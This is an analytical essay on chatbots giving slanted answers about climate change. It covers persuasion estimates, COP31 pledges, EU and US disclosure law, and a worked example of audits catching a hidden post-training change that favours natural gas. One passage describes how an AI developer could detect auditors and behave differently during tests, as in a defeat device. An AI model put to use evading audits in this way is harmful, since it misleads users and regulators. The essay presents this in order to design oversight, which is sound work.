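The experimental chatbot argued against each user's own view, so nearly everyone could shift toward the position it argued for. A real developer would push all users toward the same view, which some would already hold. If 70 million of the 100 million users already accepted that people are warming the planet, a chatbot that encouraged doubt could convert only some of those 70 million. The estimated number of people converted would fall to about 700,000.

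Different chatbots also give different answers. If the 100 million people were spread across several chatbots and only 20 million used the slanted one, the total would drop to about 140,000. Some of those people would also use a rival chatbot that contradicted it. Two chatbots with opposite slants could leave average opinion unchanged while misinforming both groups of users.

Other sources of information would probably reduce the effect further for climate change. The people in the experiment kept reading the news and talking to friends, so the 1-point estimate already reflects some influence from other sources. But politicians pay little attention to basic income, whereas most people have heard a great deal about climate change from politicians, newspapers and relatives.

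Velez and colleagues assigned the instruction at random, but real users can choose a chatbot that suits them. If people who already doubt climate change choose one that hedges, it will have fewer users to persuade. It might still stop some doubters from changing their minds, an effect the sum leaves out.

The effects also fade, though at different rates:

| Conversation | Effect at first | Effect later |
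|---|---|---|
| People's own reservations about climate change | Substantial fall in conviction | 35–40% left after one month |
| UK political issues, with GPT-4o | About 10 points | 36–42% left after one month |
| Social media and mental health, with a hidden instruction | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.06 after eight, 0.03 after nine |
| AI models in the contest with expert humans | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

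The figures for climate reservations come from *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders did worse than the models because the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

A million may be too high for all these reasons, but it could also be too low. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million users ask about climate change and get a fully slanted answer, as in the social media test. That test had about half the effect of the open conversation, or roughly 10 points here. A 10-point shift among 10 million people again gives a million. This is a crude conversion between different subjects, and views on climate are probably harder to move, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the number of people who ask.

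There is little public information on how many people ask AI systems about climate change. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Climate would be only part of that, and the figure is a share of conversations rather than users. An average across millions of people also can't predict the effect on a small group with a decision to make, such as the Canadian councils that KICLEI lobbied.

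### Years of exposure, and what an answer leaves out

The longest experiment with a slanted chatbot lasted eight weeks, but people may use the same chatbot for ten years. How much the effect would build up depends on how much of it lasts. If each eight weeks of use added 1 point and 35% of the existing effect remained after another eight weeks, as in the social media test, the total would level off at about 1.5 points. If 90% remained, the total would approach 10 points.

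The low figure looks more likely for adults with settled opinions, and Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in their weekly surveys. But a teenager who first learns about climate change from a chatbot has no earlier opinion to return to, and nobody has measured how long that first impression lasts. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Schäfer and colleagues found relatively little research on AI and climate communication from the global South, where some users get less accurate answers.

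The other large gap in the evidence is the effect of omission. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Experiments usually measure whether people come to agree with something the model wrote. They are less suited to testing an answer that correctly describes an oil company's solar farms but leaves out its plans to drill, because the reader has no false claim to accept or reject.

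The social media instruction told the model to leave out harms, but also to argue and to look for favourable sources, so we don't know how much each contributed. A better test of omission would have people research an oil company with a chatbot that gave everyone the same accurate facts, except that it left out the company's emissions for a random half. Researchers could then ask both groups how large they thought the emissions were and whether they would support a new drilling licence.

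## Disclosure and oversight of developers

Velez and colleagues knew exactly what they had told their experimental chatbot to do, but people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok know only what the developer chooses to publish about its instructions. This is one reason nobody knows how many users have received a slanted answer about climate change. In November 2026, UN bodies, governments and campaigners asked AI companies to be more open at the COP31 conference in Antalya, but all the initiatives they launched there are voluntary. Europe and the United States have some binding rules, but legislators wrote most of them to address other problems.

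### Three documents from Antalya

The Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which Brazil, the United Nations and UNESCO co-chair, launched its Priorities for Action on AI for Climate Information Integrity on 13 November. *COP31* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that the Initiative asks AI companies to assess how their systems affect climate information, publish the findings, and disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints. It also reports that the Initiative asks states to include information integrity in their national AI strategies and climate plans. In Global Issues' *COP31* (2026), UN adviser Charlotte Scaddan says the aim is to make sure people can rely on "what they're told by AI and about it".

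A company that took the first request seriously would test its own chatbot on climate questions and publish the bad results along with the good. But it would choose the questions itself, and a company that ignored the request would face no penalty. The Priorities are guidance, so companies have nothing to sign. They build on a declaration from the previous year's conference in Belém. According to IANS, 29 countries and the European Union have signed that declaration. It commits governments rather than developers.

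The second document is the Charter for Climate Information Integrity in Advertising. CAAD and the Conscious Advertising Network, a coalition that promotes responsible advertising, wrote it to help brands stop paying for climate disinformation by accident. The Media Leader's *UN-backed charter seeks to help brands stop funding climate disinformation* (2026) reports that the charter lists generative AI companies among those that have profited from disinformation. The two groups want platforms to verify every advertiser, advertisers to be able to see where their ads appear, and advertising firms to disclose their relationships with fossil fuel companies.

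These demands fit chatbots fairly well. OpenAI gives advertisers only total views and clicks, so a company that sells heat pumps can't tell whether its ad ran below a sound answer about heating or a slanted one. OpenAI could report how many of a company's ads ran beside answers on each broad subject, which would reveal very little about any one person. Giving advertisers the conversations themselves would be worse for users than the present secrecy. In April, UN News (2026) reported that the UN was already urging advertisers to demand a clearer view of AI supply chains.

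The third document, the COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, covers AI's environmental footprint but not what AI tells the public. Signatories agree to power AI with cleaner energy, manage hardware responsibly, support reporting of AI's environmental impact, and help poorer countries use AI for climate action. They also affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations". Governments can tick optional boxes in an annex, including one to "progressively request" environmental data from AI providers.

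Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* reports that a Turkish minister counted 80 endorsements of the COP31 AI pledge and 271 specific commitments on the morning of its launch. By the next day there were 90 endorsements, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Only nine came from countries, all of them small except South Korea. Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, reported that Brazil signed an AI pledge in Antalya the same day, which seems to conflict with that description if it was the same pledge. Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the pledge. Amazon declined to comment, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond. The pledge stays open for signature until COP32, and ITU plans to track progress at each year's conference through 2030.

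During COP30, the signatories of CAAD's *Climate Action Requires Truth* (2025) asked governments for a "mandatory decision" on climate information. A year later, the first draft of COP31's main decision called on "all actors" to promote information integrity. CAAD's *Big Tech “Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us”* welcomed the paragraph but pointed out that it had no enforcement mechanism. Nothing agreed at COP31 in Antalya requires developers to disclose their systems' instructions or submit to testing.

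### What developers already publish

Some developers voluntarily disclose part of how they shape their systems' answers. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat applications, and xAI has published many, but not all, of Grok's. A published prompt shows the developer's standing instructions on a given date, but not the instructions that operators add or what the developer did in training.

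OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and counted selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as steering. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. The company argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Relying on judgement may well produce better answers, but an outsider will find it harder to show that a model has broken a broad principle than a specific rule.

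Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026 and uses in training. Under it, Claude is meant to give balanced information on contested questions, but to avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic says the constitution does not cover some of its specialised models.

Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec show the aims of post-training, but not whether the training worked or whether the people who rated the answers received matching guidelines. The February 2025 Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic, yet two months later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

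Developers' own tests come closer to measuring the finished product. OpenAI wrote its political bias questions in versions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, to see whether the wording changed the answers. Anthropic released its prompt pairs so that others could run them. In Anthropic's results, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%. That same month, Global Witness was recording climate conspiracy theories in Grok's answers. Both findings can be true because prompt pairs don't check whether an answer is accurate.

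| What the developer publishes | Stage it exposes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on one date | Operators' instructions, training, display filters |
| Model Spec or constitution | The aims of post-training | Raters' guidelines, the ratings, the reward model |
| Test of political balance | Final answers to the chosen questions | The cause of any slant, and errors that affect both sides equally |

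None of these measures reveals how a chatbot's search tool ranks pages, although retrieval is the most likely source of the flattering answers about oil companies.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Few slanted climate answers would meet that test, because a regulator would have to identify both the decision and the harm. A reader misled into thinking that scientists are divided may not have made any decision as a result.

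The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before that date. The rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data that names the largest web sources. Developers must also keep technical documentation covering the main design choices in training, what the model is designed to optimise for, and its energy consumption. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public can't.

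On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is probably the only power in European law that could uncover whether a developer had told its training staff to favour oil companies, but the Commission would need a reason to investigate first.

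Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation among those risks, including strategically distorting the beliefs of a large population. Developers that sign the code agree to give the AI Office their rules for the model's behaviour and its system prompt. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code and xAI signed the chapter that contains this commitment, while Meta refused to sign any of it. The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of people who misuse a persuasive model, and it is unclear whether the code would cover a developer that quietly slants its own model.

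Since August 2026 the Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are machines. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it. Grokipedia's readers already know that Grok writes the articles. The disclosure rule would probably not apply to a European group that copied KICLEI, because residents read the letters before sending them and the letters go to councillors rather than the public.

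The Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, is better suited to the problem but covers fewer chatbots. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess each year how they affect civic debate, pay for an independent audit, and keep a public archive of advertisements. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data from them.

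X is on the list, so these duties extend to Grok where it operates within X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for a defective advertising archive and for obstructing researchers. A month later, mainly because of sexualised images, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The duties begin four months after designation.

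Undisclosed payment is easier to deal with, because European consumer law already prohibits companies from presenting paid promotion as independent editorial content and from hiding that someone paid for a higher place in search results. These rules would probably apply to a company that secretly took money for its chatbot to favour a gas boiler.

### What American law requires

No federal law requires American developers to disclose what they have told their chatbots to write about climate change. The most recent national agreement, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, sets out voluntary AI safeguards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

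In the United States, the main tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which, as later amended, prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines these as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has long treated advertising disguised as independent content as deceptive, and it expects people who endorse a product to disclose that the seller paid them. It would therefore be legally risky for a developer to take hidden payments for having its AI system recommend a gas boiler.

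The Act can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. OpenAI tells users that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that were false, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive without having to decide what a good answer about natural gas is. xAI's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" would be a much weaker basis for a case, since courts usually dismiss such vague boasts.

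Regulators mostly cannot act against slant that no one paid for. An owner who thinks climate concern is overblown and has his chatbot write accordingly is expressing an opinion, which the First Amendment strongly protects. State laws help only partly. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. A separate law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, but its definition of catastrophe does not include misleading people about the climate.

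### Publishing the instructions

The simplest additional duty would be for developers to publish every default instruction that affects contested subjects, with the date of each change. Grok's history shows how this would help. In February 2025, users found the instruction protecting Musk and Trump within days of Grok 3's release, and xAI removed it. The *New York Times* could connect later instructions to changes in Grok's answers because it had the text and the dates. This duty would let journalists do the same for every large chatbot, including those whose owners don't publicly complain about the chatbot's answers.

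Free speech is the most serious objection to mandatory disclosure in the United States. A newspaper doesn't have to publish its editors' instructions to reporters, and a developer can argue that the same protection covers its system prompts. In 2024, in a case brought by X, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as misinformation. The judges thought the law would force companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects, whereas American courts readily uphold requirements to state plain facts about a product.

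A law that applied only to climate instructions would probably face the same problem. A law requiring every large chatbot to publish its whole default prompt would be easier to defend, because it would not single out a subject or make anyone define misinformation. It might still fail, since a prompt can contain editorial judgements. A safer version would let developers either publish the prompt or tell users that it is secret. That would disclose less, but users who saw the notice would at least know that they were relying on a chatbot whose instructions they could not read.

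Companies also object that their instructions are trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to overturn California's training-data law, arguing that the summaries it requires would give away valuable information and compel the company to speak. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case went on. The objection is weak for system prompts, because Anthropic publishes its own and remains competitive, and users regularly extract prompts that companies try to hide. It is stronger for reward models and data selection methods, which cost a great deal to develop and could be copied by a rival. European law lets officials inspect such material in confidence. The public then has to trust the officials, but that is better than no outside inspection.

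### Naming sponsors and funders

A second duty would require developers and operators to disclose who pays for a chatbot and whether any sponsor or investor has a say in its answers. It would cover operators of custom chatbots as well as OpenAI. The only source for how KICLEI is funded, for instance, is the group itself. For the Gulf funds, it would be useful to disclose any agreement or request about the model's answers, because the size of a fund's shareholding reveals little about whether one exists.

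Hardly anyone reads disclosures. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About 98% failed to notice terms that passed their data to the National Security Agency and required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Labels that people see may not help much either, since a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference when a chatbot promoted books.

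This objection holds for ordinary users but is much weaker for everybody else. The students had no reason to study the terms, but a reporter, a rival company or a campaign group has a strong reason to search a register of chatbot sponsors, and can report what it finds to millions of people who never open the register. Disclosure therefore works better as a searchable public archive that preserves old versions than as another paragraph below each answer. A label still makes sense on an individual advertisement, because the user needs to know at that moment that somebody paid for it.

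### Outside audits, and who marks the answers

The Priorities ask companies to assess themselves. Repeated audits by outsiders would be more credible and wouldn't require developers to reveal how they made their models. UNESCO's audit shows that outsiders can test dozens of models, but to detect changes in the models' answers, auditors would have to ask comparable questions every few months and keep the old answers.

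Researchers who test AI systems would also need protection. Companies' terms of use often restrict automated collection of answers, and a developer can close the accounts of researchers who break them. In March 2024 hundreds of AI researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from the services it designates. Researchers elsewhere, including those testing whether a company misleads people, depend mostly on the company's goodwill.

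It is harder to settle who decides which answers are correct. Fabre followed the talks for QuotaClimat, a French campaign group that belongs to CAAD. In *COP31 : les États s'engagent contre la désinformation climatique* (2026), she reports that Saudi Arabia objected to the phrase "best available science", which appears in the Paris Agreement, and told other delegates that science can sometimes be biased. The Arab Group argued that no single institution could embody science, and resisted text that treated the IPCC as the best available source. The Holy See called the term "information integrity" vague.

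Oil exporters have an obvious interest in those arguments, but some of the arguments have merit. The IPCC does make mistakes. In 2007 it wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, an error it acknowledged in 2010. The term "information integrity" could also cover almost anything, including a campaign group's opinion of an oil company.

Auditors can avoid most of the problem by marking different kinds of questions differently. On the cause of warming, they can compare an answer with the IPCC's conclusion and its stated confidence, counting both exaggeration and denial as errors. On a carbon tax, they should check only whether the answer presents the main views fairly and gets its facts right. On an oil company's record, they can check whether the chatbot attributes the company's claims to the company and includes the figures a reader would need. They should publish retired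 questions and answers so that critics can dispute individual marks.

More than one group should assess chatbots' answers about climate change. Many American conservatives will not accept a verdict from UNESCO, which the United States is due to leave at the end of 2026, and Global Witness campaigns against the oil industry. If a university, a campaign group and a climate sceptic had the same access and published their methods, readers could see where their results agreed. For example, if a chatbot invented a UN projection, all three would probably identify it as false, whatever they thought of net zero.

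Some campaigners want more than audits. Down To Earth's *‘Truth is climate action’, say nations signing declaration to combat climate disinformation* reports that 375 organisations and experts called in 2025 for binding frameworks to hold governments, platforms and companies accountable for spreading or enabling climate falsehoods. Penalties for falsehood would require an official to decide what is false, and who that official is changes with elections.

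An administration that regards climate science as a hoax could use a power to punish false answers against accurate ones. American officials have already tried to influence what AI models say. The "woke AI" order does so through federal purchasing. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, invoked consumer protection law to demand records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In December 2025 Trump told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".

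Requiring developers to disclose a model's instructions is less dangerous than letting officials dictate its answers. Disclosure could still help a hostile official, since Bailey's successors could single out a published instruction to follow the IPCC and attack it. But officials have been able to demand such records without any disclosure law, and companies can give in to them privately. If a developer that gave in had to publish its new instruction, the public would at least learn that it had changed. The safest rules would let regulators compel publication and punish false statements about a model, but not order a different answer on a disputed subject. Courts and independent auditors would still have to enforce that limit against a determined government.

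### A hidden change in post-training

Developers can hide a slant most easily in post-training, so it is a good test of these proposals. Suppose a developer wants to please customers in the energy industry, and a manager adds a line to the raters' guidelines: "Prefer answers that recognise the practical benefits of natural gas." The raters begin to favour short, positive answers that don't mention methane. Methane is the main component of natural gas, and when it leaks, it traps far more heat than the same mass of CO₂. The share of the model's answers about gas and the climate that leave out methane rises from 10% to 40%.

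That shift requires a reward gap of only about 1.8β, according to the formula in the first section. If β is 0.1, raters would have to choose the answer without methane about 54 times in 100, and someone reading through their ratings probably wouldn't notice such a slight preference.

If a developer added a sentence about practical benefits to its training guidelines, almost none of the existing disclosures would reveal the change. The system prompt and the published rules for the model's behaviour would stay the same, and the European summary of training data is too general to show one new line. A test that compares the model's arguments for and against gas drilling could also miss the change, because the model might leave methane out of both. Even a duty to publish the guidelines might not help, since the sentence would look harmless until someone measured its effect.

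Suppose outside auditors ask the model 1,000 climate questions every three months, 50 on each of 20 subjects, and one of the subjects is gas. If 4% of the answers on the other subjects have a serious fault, the total before and after the change would look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers about gas | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Faulty answers on the other subjects | 38 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
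| Overall rate | 4.3% | 5.8% |

The overall rate would not reveal the developer's slant, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one in eight comparisons. A gap as large as the one for gas would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand. Even with 20 subjects to check, the probability that at least one would show such a large gap by chance is only 2% or 3%. An audit that reported each subject separately would therefore catch the slant, which a single score for each chatbot would miss.

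A more careful developer might settle for a rise from 10% to 20%. With 50 questions, auditors would usually miss that rise. They would need about 200 questions on gas in each round for an 80% chance of detecting it. Marking the answers takes much more work than asking the questions. If three people each spent four minutes on every answer, 1,000 answers would take 200 hours of work. Auditors could reduce this by using software to compare each new set of answers with the last one, so that people review only the subjects where the answers had changed.

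The developer might also try to recognise the auditors. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during the test. An AI company could do something similar if the audit always came from the same accounts or reused the same questions. Auditors would have to write new questions for each round, word them as ordinary people do, and send some through ordinary accounts.

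Once they had found the shift, they could narrow down its source. If it also appeared through the developer interface, with no search tool and no system prompt, the cause would almost certainly be the model itself. But they still could not tell whether the shift came from the new guideline, a change in the training text, or an accident.

The proposal therefore needs a second part, a dated log in which developers record every change to their training data, raters' guidelines and reward models, and who approved it. If an audit found a large shift between two tests that the company couldn't explain, a regulator could confidentially inspect the entries made between those tests and publish a conclusion. In the gas example, the inspector would have three months of entries to read and would know to look for changes concerning gas. The new line in the raters' guidelines would show that the company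 had told its raters to favour gas, but proving that it had done so for its customers would take an email or a witness.

A dishonest company could leave the line about gas out of its log. European law allows fines for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading documents, and an employee who knew about the omission could report it. If the log was complete and contained nothing about gas, the most likely explanation would be an accident, and the developer would still need to fix the fault.
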